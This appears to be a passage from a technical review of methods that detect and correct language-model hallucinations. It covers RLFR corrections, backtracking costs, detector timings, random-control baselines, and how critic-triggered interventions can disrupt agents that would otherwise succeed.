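| Claims per answer | 63.6 | 59.1 | Yes |
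| Share of pairwise comparisons won | 49.1% | 50.9% | No |
| MMLU | 69.2 | 67.2 | No |
| Nine other benchmarks | Varies | Within one point of the original | No |
| Answers that broke down | Not applicable | About 3% | Yes |

Training alone did not reduce the number of claims the model made. The 7% drop mentioned earlier appeared only when the text included corrections. The model may have become more cautious, or the corrections may have left less room for other claims, since they count toward the answer's maximum length. Counting how many answers reached that limit would help distinguish these explanations. When the original model wrote the corrections, the claim count was 61.3, a smaller drop.

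In the pairwise comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 999 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's in 508. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the test rules out a large loss of quality but not a small one. It is also weak evidence about fluency alone, because the judge had to consider factual accuracy along with completeness, clarity and specificity. The trained model made fewer false claims, which could have offset a loss of clarity. The more serious limitation is that neither set of answers contained corrections, so the comparison didn't test the effect of the interruptions that a user would see.

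Prasad and colleagues describe all the benchmark results as comparable, which is fair except for MMLU. That test has about 14,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the two-point drop. The model may have lost some knowledge. It may also have started phrasing its answers in ways the scoring program missed, since the program used pattern matching to find the final answer in the model's text.

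The other benchmarks are weak evidence of how well the model writes. Five of them compare the probabilities the model assigns to supplied answers, so it writes nothing. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the original model scored 23.3 in this evaluation but has a published score of 83.8. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting, answer extraction or scoring may explain such gaps. Whatever lowered the score that much could also hide a change caused by training.

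They also measured how far training had moved the model's token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. It averaged 0.013 to 0.015 per token on true claims and 0.017 to 0.019 on false ones. These small values suggest that the model's style changed little. The paper's text gives the difference between true and false claims as 10–20%, but the figures in its table imply 24–31%. The values also varied a lot between answers.

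Reading the answers gives the clearest evidence of harm. In one example, a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. The model corrected a detail near the start, then wrongly retracted a later claim, saying it had never heard of the case. For the rest of the answer, it kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues trace such breakdowns to an early, incorrect correction that contradicts the premise of the question. An earlier version of the system had a different fault, where the probe flagged the text right after each correction and triggered another. Adding line breaks after the corrections stopped these loops.

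Evaluators need to count breakdowns separately because averages would not show that 3% of answers had broken down. If those answers contained no claims, the mean number of claims per answer would fall by less than two. If they lost every pairwise comparison while the rest split evenly, the win rate would fall from 50% to 48.5%, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 pairs.

### Measuring speed

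Four figures describe how long a user waits:

- Time to first token is the delay between sending the prompt and seeing the first token.
- Time per token is the average gap between tokens after that.
- Total time runs from sending the prompt to seeing the end of the answer.
- The average total time of the slowest 5% of requests shows how bad the delays can get.

The average over the slowest 5% of outputs matters for backtracking because a few difficult prompts can use far more steps than the rest. Suppose 3% of summaries reach the 2,000-step limit in CoBa, the backtracking method of Liu and colleagues, and take 2,100 steps including the fallback, while every other summary takes 100. The mean rises from 100 steps to 160. The 95th percentile, a common way to report slow requests, stays at 100 because all the slow summaries lie beyond it. The average over the slowest 5% is 1,300 steps.

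Truncation looks fast because it produces shorter answers. At 25 milliseconds per token, a 500-token answer takes 12.5 seconds. If truncation stops it after 125 tokens, the answer takes about 3.1 seconds plus the detector's time, which looks like a fourfold improvement. Vanilla generation with a 125-token limit would be just as fast. Evaluations therefore need to report output length and coverage alongside total time, and include a vanilla run cut to the same lengths to show whether the intervention itself saved any time.

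Time per token can favour long answers. The model has to process the prompt before it writes anything, and if the average includes that fixed time, a longer answer spreads it over more tokens. A method that writes longer answers could then have a lower time per token even though the user waits longer.

A single speed figure can depend heavily on other design choices, as it does for DESCAPE, a system by Ryu and colleagues. DESCAPE runs a beam search with five partial answers and uses a probe to lower the scores of risky next tokens, so it doesn't need to go back and delete text. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 27.53 milliseconds per token, compared with 24.96 for greedy decoding. That is an overhead of 10%, compared with 14% on a Mistral model and 8% on a Qwen model. The probe saves time, since the full calculation it approximates took 53.57 milliseconds per token on Llama.

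However, ordinary beam search, without a probe, took 38.45 milliseconds, which is longer than DESCAPE took. Adding a probe should not make beam search faster, so the difference probably comes from DESCAPE's early-stopping rule, which ends the search once a finished answer scores higher than every unfinished one. Without this rule, DESCAPE took 56.1 milliseconds per token on a sample of 100 questions, more than twice as long as greedy decoding. The 10% overhead therefore reflects both the probe and the stopping rule. To measure how much time the probe alone adds, an evaluator would have to give ordinary beam search the same stopping rule.

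Speed figures are also hard to interpret without the hardware, the numerical precision, the lengths of the prompts and answers, and the batch size, which is the number of sequences the hardware processes together. When a graphics processor (GPU) serves a single user, it spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and it can often use the same weights to extend several sequences with little added delay. On a busy server, those extra sequences take capacity from other users. A method that keeps five partial answers may therefore add almost no delay for a single user but slow a busy server considerably. Testing at both a small and a realistic batch size would show the difference.

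### Text that the system may withdraw

Chat programs usually show each token as soon as the model writes it. A system that might delete some of that text can either show it at once and let the reader watch some of it disappear, or hold it back until no rule can remove it.

The second option delays the first token until the model has written as much text as the rule might delete. If the rule can delete up to 30 tokens, the delay is 0.75 seconds at 25 milliseconds per token. If the rule can return to the start of the answer, or replace the whole answer with "I don't know", the system has to hold everything back, so the time to first token equals the total time, which is 12.5 seconds for a 500-token answer. Retries also interrupt the stream. Three attempts of 30 tokens each would cause a pause of up to 2.25 seconds once the held-back text runs out. Evaluators should record when each token reaches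 the reader, which may be well after the model wrote it, and report the longest pause.

RLFR avoids this delay because it leaves the error visible and adds a correction after it. But timing the research program would not show how fast a live version would run. In the steps Prasad and colleagues list, the program writes a full answer, finds the earliest flagged claim, inserts a correction and generates the rest again. With six evenly spaced corrections, it would write roughly four answers' worth of text. A program that checked each claim as it appeared would avoid most of that work.

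### How long detectors take

Hussain and Kantarcioglu timed their detectors on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows a selection of these timings, with each detector's AUC on the same questions.

| Detector | Time per prompt | Memory | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT-logp | 2.1 ms | 11 MB | 0.615 |
| HaMI | 14.6 ms | 689 MB | 0.609 |
| SAPLMA | 111 ms | 635 MB | 0.751 |
| DRIFT-concat | 541 ms | 2,539 MB | 0.737 |
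| DRIFT | 1,191 ms | 4,243 MB | 0.729 |
| LT-SVD | 3,377 ms | 1 MB | 0.545 |

DRIFT-logp uses only token probabilities, while SAPLMA reads the hidden state at one layer and DRIFT compares several layers. On one of the benchmarks with supplied answers, the slower detectors were not more accurate. SAPLMA had the highest AUC, and it took about a tenth of DRIFT's time. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with ten fresh samples, is far slower. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that it needs about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt.

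These times exclude the time needed to obtain the hidden states. The study reports another 9.6 milliseconds per prompt for that, after a one-time delay of 15.6 seconds. One caption describes both figures as time spent loading from disk, so they may not include running the model. This extra time matters less for a detector that works during generation, because the model computes its hidden states then anyway.

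The larger problem is that each figure is the time for one check of a finished answer. A system that intervenes during generation has to check every token, or at least every sentence. If each check took as long as in the table, 500 checks would add one second with DRIFT-logp, 55 seconds with SAPLMA and almost ten minutes with DRIFT.

A well-built live detector could be much faster. SAPLMA's score on this model is a weighted sum of 8,192 numbers, which a modern processor can compute in far less than a millisecond. Most of its 111 milliseconds was probably spent handling data. The only reliable way to measure how much time a detector adds is to time the complete system with and without it.

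### The cost of backtracking

The number of extra tokens depends on the number of flags in an answer ($n$), the number of tokens the model writes at each retry ($k$), the probability that the detector accepts a retry ($q$), and the maximum number of retries per flag ($m$).

Every flag leads to a first retry. A second happens only if the detector rejects the first, which has probability $1-q$. A third happens only if it rejects both, with probability $(1-q)^2$, and so on. The expected number of retries per flag is therefore

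$$1 + (1-q) + (1-q)^2 + \dots + (1-q)^{m-1} = \frac{1-(1-q)^m}{q}$$

Multiplying by the number of flags and the tokens per retry gives the expected number of extra tokens:

$$E = nk\,\frac{1-(1-q)^m}{q}$$

If a 500-token answer has 10 flags, and each flag triggers up to three 30-token retries with an acceptance probability of 0.5 per retry, the retries add 525 tokens on average. This roughly doubles the amount of text the model has to write. At 25 milliseconds per token, the answer takes about 26 seconds instead of 12.5. The time per token is still 25 milliseconds if the evaluator counts every token the model wrote, but it is 51 milliseconds if the evaluator counts only the tokens in the final answer. Studies of backtracking need to state which count they use.

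The acceptance probability also determines how often the system runs out of retries.

| Acceptance probability | Retries per flag | Extra tokens | Flags that use up all three retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.44 | 732 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 525 | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 372 | 0.8% |

Even with the middle row's 12.5% chance that a flag uses up its retries, 74% of answers with ten flags will have at least one that does. If the fallback is to abstain from the whole answer, the system would withhold about three-quarters of these answers.

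Ten flags is realistic for a long answer. In tests by Prasad and colleagues, a probe flagged about 12 claims in each of the original model's answers. Many flags can be false alarms. In the earlier example of a probe with a 10% false-alarm rate, 90 of its 160 flags fell on true claims. If the detector accepted retries equally often for true and false flagged claims, about 295 of the 525 extra tokens would go toward rewriting claims that were already true.

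The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, which is too optimistic. A model may be reliable on some facts and unreliable on others. Suppose the acceptance probability is 0.9 for half of the flags and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 0.5, but the expected number of tokens rises to 573, and the share of flags that use up all three retries rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. Evaluators should therefore report the acceptance rate for each attempt, because the rate will probably fall after the first.

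The formula also assumes that the program can resume from an earlier point with little recomputation. Language models normally keep a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text they have already processed. A program that backtracks can keep the stored results for the text before the deletion and discard the rest. If the serving software doesn't allow this, the program must process the prompt and the text it kept again on every retry.

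### Spending the same compute on vanilla generation

With those 525 extra tokens, the vanilla model could write a second complete answer. An equal-compute baseline would therefore sample two vanilla answers and keep one. The selection rule must not use information about which claims are true. A natural choice is to run the system's own detector on both answers and keep the one with fewer flags per claim, with a minimum length so that the rule doesn't simply favor short answers. If backtracking can't beat this baseline, its gain over a single vanilla answer may come from having more attempts.

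To estimate how strong the baseline might be, suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each with an independent 30% chance of being false. On average, six will be false, with a standard deviation of about two. A perfect selection rule that chose the better of two such answers would leave about 4.8 false claims on average, raising factual precision from 70% to 76%. A real detector would do worse, but choosing between samples would help more if some were much better than others overall. Backtracking can keep the good parts of an answer and retry only the bad ones, and comparing it with this baseline shows whether that helps.

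The quality of the selection rule can matter more than the number of samples. Prasad and colleagues sampled up to 256 candidate repairs for each flagged claim from the original, untrained model. They chose the best candidate using probes in one version and the model's own grades in the other. The table shows the share of correctly flagged false claims that the chosen candidate fixed or properly retracted.

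| Candidates per flag | Probes choose | The model's own grades choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 24% | 20% |
| 32 | 31% | 22% |
| 256 | 34% | 22% |

When the model graded the candidates itself, nearly all of the benefit came from the first few. An equal-compute baseline with such a weak selection rule would waste most of its samples and make backtracking look better than it is.

Using more candidates also made the system more likely to correct or retract true claims that the probe had flagged by mistake. The system first took a majority vote among the candidates on whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, then chose the best candidate for that action. With a single candidate, it left these true claims intact 37% of the time. With 256 candidates, it did so less than 1% of the time, because votes to keep the claim were almost always outnumbered.

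RLFR's main result used 32 candidates per flag. With about six flags per answer and about 180 tokens per candidate (the average during training), that is roughly 35,000 tokens per answer. The full text sequences in training averaged about 3,500 tokens, so that many tokens would be enough for around ten more complete answers. Using one candidate per flag would take about 1,100 tokens. By the formula and figures in the paper's appendix, one candidate per flag cut hallucinations by about 57%, compared with 58% for 32.

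Methods that generate the same number of tokens can have different waiting times. A server can write several vanilla answers, or several candidates for one repair, in parallel, but successive retries must run one after another. Some methods also use much of their compute on text that the reader never sees. Lookahead, which discards many drafts, took 108 hours to write 5,000 news summaries in tests by Liu and colleagues, or about 78 seconds each. A token budget has to include discarded drafts, and the total has to include the detector's computation.

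## What do random actions rule out?

A learned policy can beat vanilla generation and both fixed rules without making good decisions. Suppose it usually backtracks at a flag and occasionally truncates. Always-backtrack wastes retries on facts the model can't generate correctly, and always-truncate discards most of the answer. A mixture of the two could do better than either, even if the action were chosen at random. Random controls test whether the policy's decisions improve on such a random mixture.

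### Four controls

Each control copies part of the tested system and replaces the rest with chance or a simple rule.

| Control | What it copies | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random action at each flag | The detector and the list of actions | Whether the policy beats an arbitrary mix of actions |
| Matched random baseline | The detector, the actions and how often the policy takes each one | Whether the policy matches actions to the right flags |
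| The policy's actions at random moments | The actions and their number in each answer | Whether the detector's timing matters |
| Cuts at the policy's answer lengths, with no detector | The lengths of the answers | Whether shorter answers explain the gain |

The matched random baseline is the most direct test of a learned choice of action, because it changes only which action each flag gets. The control that acts at random moments tests the detector instead. If the policy beats that control, a rule that always backtracks when the same detector raises a flag might beat it too.

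A random control gives a fairer comparison if it acts only where the detector could have acted. If the detector scores only names and dates, for example, the control can choose at random from the names and dates in the answer. A control that chose from all tokens would often act on words like "the", which the detector never flags.

### Why uniform choice is too easy to beat

Suppose the available actions are to continue, backtrack or truncate, and an answer has ten flags. Uniform random choice truncates at a third of flags, so fewer than 2% of answers reach the end. A policy that truncates at a random 5% of flags would let 60% of them finish. This policy also ignores the text, but it would score much higher on coverage, and probably higher on F1@K, because it truncates less often.

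The evaluator can also weaken the uniform baseline by accident. If the evaluator added "abstain" to the list of actions, the baseline would end the answer at half of all flags, while a policy that never abstains would perform as before. Beating uniform choice is therefore a minimum requirement when some actions are drastic.

### The gain from matching actions to states

For a single decision, a short derivation shows what the matched random baseline measures. Let $s$ be the state at a flag, which includes the prompt, the text so far and the detector's score. The policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected score of the finished answer if it does. Averaged over the states in which flags occur, the policy's score is

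$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)\right]$$

The policy's overall frequency for each action is $p_a = \mathbb{E}_s[\pi(a \mid s)]$. The matched random baseline uses these frequencies in every state, so its score is

$$V_{\text{match}} = \sum_a p_a\,\mathbb{E}_s[Q(s,a)]$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives, for each action, the average of a product minus the product of two averages. That is the definition of a covariance, so

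$$V_\pi - V_{\text{match}} = \sum_a \mathrm{Cov}_s\big(\pi(a \mid s),\,Q(s,a)\big)$$

The sum is positive if the policy tends to choose each action in the states where that action works better than the alternatives. Easy prompts, on which every action scores well, don't inflate the sum. The policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so if a prompt raises the value of every action by the same amount, the sum doesn't change.

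A fixed rule has zero gain because its probabilities never change. A policy whose choices vary with something irrelevant also has zero gain, and a policy that chooses badly has negative gain.

The formula for $V_{\text{match}}$ is also a weighted average of the scores of the fixed rules. For a single decision, random mixing therefore can't beat the best fixed rule, and any policy that does must have a positive covariance. But a policy with a positive covariance can still lose to a fixed rule if it uses a poor action too often.

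### The same comparison in medicine

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate rules for deciding which patients to treat. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, compare such a rule with random treatment of the same proportion of patients. They call the difference the population average prescriptive effect. With only two actions, the covariances above combine into one:

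$$\mathrm{Cov}_s\big(\pi(\text{treat} \mid s),\; Q(s,\text{treat}) - Q(s,\text{don't treat})\big)$$

*Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (Li and Imai, 2024) gives this form, which is the covariance between the rule's decision and the treatment's effect on the individual patient.

Imai and Li use two hypothetical rules to show why the proportion treated matters. The first treats 80% of patients and has the better average outcome, but treating a random 80% would do even better. The second treats 20% and does better than treating a random 20%. The first rule has good outcomes because the treatment helps most people, even though the rule chooses patients worse than random selection would. Similarly, a policy that backtracks at 80% of flags could score high because backtracking usually helps, even if the policy chooses flags worse than random selection would.

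Their analysis assumes that treatment helps on average. If treatment does harm on average, the best random rule is to treat nobody. Similarly, if backtracking usually makes answers worse, a policy could beat its matched random baseline and still lose to vanilla generation, so the vanilla baseline is still needed.

It is also a poor way to rank two policies that act at different rates. Li and Imai show that the largest possible gain is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the proportion treated, if the variation in treatment effects stays the same. By that formula, a policy that acts on 2% of flags has 28% as much room for improvement as one that acts on half of them. Li and Imai recommend comparing the average outcomes of two rules that treat the same proportion. Imai and Li extend this to a range of proportions by plotting a rule's average outcome at each one and measuring the area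 between that curve and the line for random treatment. An evaluator could draw such a curve for a mitigation system by varying how many flags the policy may act on.

A program can save the text generated up to a flag and continue from it many times under each action, which gives a direct estimate of $Q(s,a)$. This isn't possible in medicine, where a patient either receives the treatment or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes.

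### Several decisions in one answer

The derivation assumes that the policy and the baseline act on the same states. This is true at the first flag, but their actions then change the text and the flags that follow. Truncation removes all later flags, and backtracking may create new ones. The medical analysis assumes that treating one patient doesn't affect another, but acting on one flag can affect others in the same answer. An evaluator therefore has to run the random baseline from beginning to end and score its answers, because adding up covariances from the policy's own logs would give the wrong result.

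Action frequencies are also harder to match when a policy makes repeated decisions within an answer. Suppose a policy always truncates at the tenth flag, so it truncates at 10% of the flags it sees. A random baseline that truncates at each flag with 10% probability would cut most answers earlier, but leave 35% of them uncut after ten flags. Both truncate at the same rate per flag, but their answers differ in length and coverage.

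One solution is to adjust the baseline's probabilities until its average number of each action per answer matches the policy's. Another is to replay, on each prompt, the sequence of actions that the policy took on a different prompt with a similar number of flags. Replaying preserves patterns such as backtracking twice and then truncating, but removes any connection between the actions and the text.

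When a policy makes many decisions per answer, a random mixture of actions can beat every fixed rule. Occasional truncation ends an answer that always-backtrack would keep retrying, and frequent backtracking preserves more of the answer than always-truncate does. The matched random baseline may therefore be harder to beat than either fixed rule.

### Random timing in image description

HALMES, the system by Hu and colleagues that switches contrastive decoding on and off, is one of the few to have been tested against random timing. Its detector measures how the model divides its attention among the image, the prompt and the text generated so far. Because the system has only one action, a control that acts at random with the same frequency is equivalent to one that moves the system's actions to random moments.

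The system used contrastive decoding at about 70% of steps. It may have outperformed constant intervention simply because contrastive decoding does harm when overused, in which case switching it off for any 30% of steps would help. Hu and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 images. A random control used contrastive decoding at 30%, 50% or 70% of steps, and a periodic control used it at three, five or seven of every ten steps. The table shows averages over five versions of contrastive decoding.

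| Intervention | Mentioned objects that were hallucinated | Captions with a hallucinated object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nucleus sampling) | 14.45% | 37.02% | 38.77% |
| Constant | 13.11% | 36.44% | 40.68% |
| Random, 30% of steps | 13.90% | 36.90% | 40.86% |
| Random, 50% | 13.90% | 36.63% | 42.71% |
| Random, 70% | 14.60% | 36.85% | 40.80% |
| Periodic, 30% | 14.18% | 35.63% | 41.06% |
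| Periodic, 50% | 14.28% | 36.86% | 41.60% |
| Periodic, 70% | 14.67% | 36.48% | 41.03% |
| HALMES | 12.29% | 32.40% | 44.81% |

HALMES had the lowest hallucination rates and the highest coverage, so it did not reduce hallucination by mentioning fewer objects. Neither control at 70% improved on constant intervention, which is evidence against the idea that any reduction in intervention would have helped.

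The results for random timing are odd, though. If each step had an independent effect, intervening at a random 70% of steps would move the rate about 70% of the way from its value with no intervention to its value with constant intervention, or to 13.5%. Both controls were more than a point higher than that, and slightly worse than no intervention. Frequent switching may disrupt the text, or chance may move these figures by about a point. If the cause is chance, the 0.8-point lead over constant intervention would mean little, but the 2.3-point lead over random timing would still be suggestive.

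The number of affected captions is also uncertain. Even with 500 independent captions for each method, the difference between 32.4% and 36.85% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Using the same images for both methods should narrow that margin, but the published table has no confidence intervals.

The study's larger test had no random controls, but it also showed less hallucination when the detector was added to constant intervention. The share of hallucinated objects fell in all ten comparisons, by an average of 2.0 points on Qwen3VL-8B and 1.8 on InternVL3.5-8B. The average gain in coverage was only 1.0 point on Qwen3VL-8B and zero on InternVL3.5-8B, compared with 4.1 points on the 100 images.

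Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. On AMBER, which also tests image description, the share of responses with a hallucination fell by an average of 5.7 points on InternVL3.5-8B but rose by 0.4 on Qwen3VL-8B. On MMHal-Bench, which asks varied questions about images, the hallucination rate fell in eight of ten comparisons and rose by as much as 5.3 points in the other two. Scores on a fourth benchmark, Bingo, barely changed, with four gains, five losses and one tie. In most settings, selective intervention fixed around 60% of the outputs that constant intervention had made worse, but it also worsened some that constant intervention had improved.

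The 70% figure is surprisingly high. In offline tests, the detector flagged 86–87% of the passages leading up to a hallucinated object and 13–20% of the others. If about 14% of objects are hallucinated, it should be active for roughly a quarter of the text. The two thresholds that stop the system from reacting to brief changes in the score may keep it on for longer. The detector may also raise many more false alarms during generation than it did offline. Either way, HALMES seems to work mostly by finding the 30% of steps where contrastive decoding should be off.

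Long active stretches would also make the random control less comparable, because it switches on and off every few steps. The periodic control has runs of seven steps and did no better, so rapid switching is probably not the whole explanation. Replaying one caption's on-off pattern on another image would settle the question, because it keeps the length of every run.

### Random choices inside an action

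Randomness can also replace part of an action, as when Bendre and colleagues substituted noise for the contrastive adjustment. *STEAR* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a system for answering questions about videos, shows how different the conclusions can be. It intervenes when the model is very uncertain about the next token. It feeds the 10% of image patches that receive the most attention back into the model's middle layers, then lowers the scores of tokens that remain likely when those patches appear in the wrong order or lose their variation over time.

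The researchers removed one part of the system at a time and measured accuracy on two tests of video hallucination.

| Version | EventHallusion | VidHalluc (yes/no questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 47.43% | 41.02% |
| Full system | 54.77% | 44.14% |
| Acts on every token | 48.41% | 41.91% |
| Uses random patches | 54.03% | 43.86% |

Acting on every token eliminated most of the gain on both tests, so constant intervention was much worse than selective intervention. This does not show that uncertainty was a good way to choose when to intervene, because acting on fewer tokens might have helped however the system chose them. Comparison with a random trigger of the same frequency, like the one for HALMES, would test whether choosing tokens by uncertainty contributed to the gain.

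With patches chosen at random, the system kept about 90% of its gain on both tests, so most of the benefit came from something other than the choice of patches. Fan and colleagues treat the small drop as evidence that their selection method matters. On EventHallusion, the drop would be three questions if the test has 409, a size that fits nearly all the scores. The unmodified model's score differs by about the same amount between two of the paper's tables (46.70% and 47.43%).

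### Uniform choice among plausible tokens

Choosing uniformly at random can be a hard baseline to beat if every option is reasonable. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that chooses among possible next tokens in mathematical reasoning. To measure how much the choice matters, they first took every token with a probability of at least 1% at points where the model was uncertain, and generated 128 continuations from each. On average, the best candidate led to a correct answer 7.3 percentage points more often than the worst.

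In the single-decision comparison, choosing a candidate uniformly at random led to a correct answer 3.55 points less often than choosing the best candidate. Choosing with the best probe reduced this gap to 3.23 points, a gain of about 0.3 points per decision.

In the next test, a probe could make up to 64 decisions in one piece of reasoning. All methods began with the same 4,000 tokens. Over the next 4,000, each method used its own rule to select tokens at uncertain points, and the model then finished the solution 128 times. The test used 100 problems, with two runs of each.

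| How the token was chosen | Correct answers | Gain over standard sampling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling, no intervention | 50.2% | |
| Most probable candidate | 50.6% | 0.4 (−3.5 to 4.2) |
| Uniform random candidate | 51.8% | 1.6 (−2.0 to 5.3) |
| Candidate preferred by the probe | 54.5% | 4.3 (0.6 to 8.3) |

Choosing actions uniformly at random produced more than a third of the probe's gain, though the gain from random choice could be due to chance. The probe beat random choice by 2.7 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 6.2. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that the whole intervention beat standard sampling, but not that the probe selected actions better than random choice did. With a limit of eight decisions, the probe scored 0.8 points below random choice, and there was no clear difference between them at any limit.

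The per-decision figure was not enough to predict these results, because each choice changes the later text and the model can often recover from a poor token. Multiplying 0.3 points by 64 would give a gain of about 20 points, many times what the probe achieved.

The experiment also shows why random baselines need repeated runs. Standard sampling got 47.0% of the answers right in one run and 53.4% in the other. Within each run, the methods shared random draws, which reduces the effect of this variation on comparisons between them.

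A matched random baseline for this probe would have to choose likely and unlikely tokens as often as the probe does. For example, if the probe chose the second most probable candidate 30% of the time, the baseline would choose it at random 30% of the time. Uniform random choice may select likely and unlikely tokens at different rates than the probe, so part of the probe's lead could come from its preference for likely or unlikely tokens.

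### Errors toward the end of long answers

A control that truncates as often as the policy can still produce answers of different lengths from the policy's. Length matters because the risk of hallucination often changes with position in the answer. The biographies discussed earlier became less accurate as they went on, and *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in summaries.

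In one study, models summarized documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and a separate model scored how well the source supported each fact in each fifth of the summary. In Llama-3.1-8B's long summaries of Wikipedia articles, the average score fell from about 0.75 in the first fifth to 0.62 in the last. Its summaries of scientific papers and government reports also became less faithful toward the end.

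Scores for human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the researchers conclude that the nature of summarization alone doesn't explain the decline. But their scoring method may exaggerate the decline because it compares each fact with one piece of the source at a time. A closing sentence that correctly combines several pieces could get a low score.

As with the biographies, shortening these summaries would raise their average score. For Llama's summaries of 8,000-token documents, the five parts scored 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. If each part contained the same number of facts, removing the last fifth would raise the average from 0.70 to 0.72, and keeping only the first fifth would raise it to 0.76.

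The effect depends on the model. Mistral-7B's summaries showed no consistent decline, and for 7,000-token documents the last fifth scored slightly higher than the first (0.85 versus 0.82). A short answer from that model might look no more faithful than a long one, so the length control needs to use the same model and task as the main test.

Cutting the vanilla answer to each prompt to the length of the policy's answer is a flawed way to build the control under greedy decoding or with a shared random seed, because the two answers are then identical until the first intervention. If the policy only truncated, the shortened vanilla answer would be exactly the policy's answer, so the control would include the benefit of the detector's timing.

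The control should therefore take its lengths from other prompts. An evaluator can group prompts whose vanilla answers have similar lengths, then shuffle the policy's cutoff points within each group. The control should cut at the same kind of boundary as the policy, such as the end of a sentence, and the evaluator should check that the average lengths still match.

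## Why can acting on an accurate detector make results worse?

An intervention can correct an output that would have been wrong, but it can also make one wrong that would have been right. Which happens more often depends not only on the detector's accuracy but also on what the system does after a flag and how the model responds.

Vasudev and colleagues count both effects by running the same tasks with and without intervention. They study agents, which take a series of actions, such as running searches, before answering, but the same method works for any output that is either right or wrong. The table shows one of their runs, in which the model Qwen-3-8B answered 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts.

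| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without intervention | 35 | 7 (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without intervention | 11 (disruptions) | 47 |

Success fell from 58% to 54%. Three rates describe the change:

- The failure rate $p$ is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, here 42%.
- The recovery rate $r$ is the share of those failures that the intervention repairs, here 7 out of 42, or 17%.
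- The disruption rate $d$ is the share of successes that it breaks, here 11 out of 58, or 19%.

Recoveries make up $p \cdot r$ of all tasks and disruptions make up $(1-p) \cdot d$, so

$$\Delta\text{success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

The change is positive when $pr + pd > d$, which gives the condition for a gain:

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In this run the threshold is a 53% failure rate, but the agent failed only 42% of the time. The intervention therefore repaired too few failures to make up for the successes it broke.

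The same two rates also limit what repeated intervention can achieve. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits self-correction into keeping right answers, with probability $1-d$, and fixing wrong ones, with probability $r$. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if both rates stay constant, accuracy converges to $r/(r+d)$ whatever its starting value. With the rates above, success would fall from 58% toward 47%. The predicted curves closely matched accuracy over five rounds of self-correction on several models, though the rates could change if the easiest errors get fixed first.

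### A good critic and worse agents

The detector in these experiments was a "critic", a small model that predicted from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail. Its AUC was 0.936 on 1,372 held-out samples, although these came from only 21 tasks. When the predicted probability of failure passed 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (rollback) or let the action stand and added a warning. The researchers tested four versions, using each intervention with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence.

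The table compares success without intervention to success with the best of the four versions. GAIA tests general assistants on 30 tasks, and ALFWorld has 202 simulated household tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | Best version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
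| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

Picking the best of four versions biases the comparison toward intervention, but even so, no agent improved on HotPotQA or GAIA. (The 38.5% figure seems to average only two of the three runs, and all three average 38.0%.) The largest gain, 2.8 points on ALFWorld, has a one-sided p-value of 0.014. If that p-value is uncorrected, like those in the paper's tables, correcting for the four versions would raise it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain only as directional evidence.

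All the observed disruptions were on tasks that the agent had solved within its first two steps. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the agent correctly answered "Gweilo" at once. After three interventions, it changed its answer to Chinese characters, which didn't match the expected English spelling. Repeated interventions can also use up an agent's steps before it answers. On HotPotQA, the share of tasks that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

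The study's combined recovery and disruption counts for HotPotQA and GAIA are inconsistent with these results. For GLM-4.7, the study reports 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a large net gain. But the counts for the single run above are consistent with its success rates.

### How much of the harm came from bad flags?

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is how the agent responds to correction, rather than failure prediction, but their figures suggest that incorrect flags caused much of the harm.

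In the run above, 78 of the 100 tasks triggered at least three interventions. Only 42 tasks would have failed without intervention, so at least 36 of the 58 tasks the agent would have solved also triggered at least three, a per-task false-alarm rate of at least 62%. The critic's AUC of 0.94 shows that it usually ranked failures above successes, but a threshold can still flag most of both.

Success with rollback stayed below the 57% achieved without intervention at every threshold tested between 0.4 and 0.9. It ranged from 43% to 54%, with no clear trend. Differences of a few points mean little, since the same setting scored 51% in this test and 54.7% in the main one.

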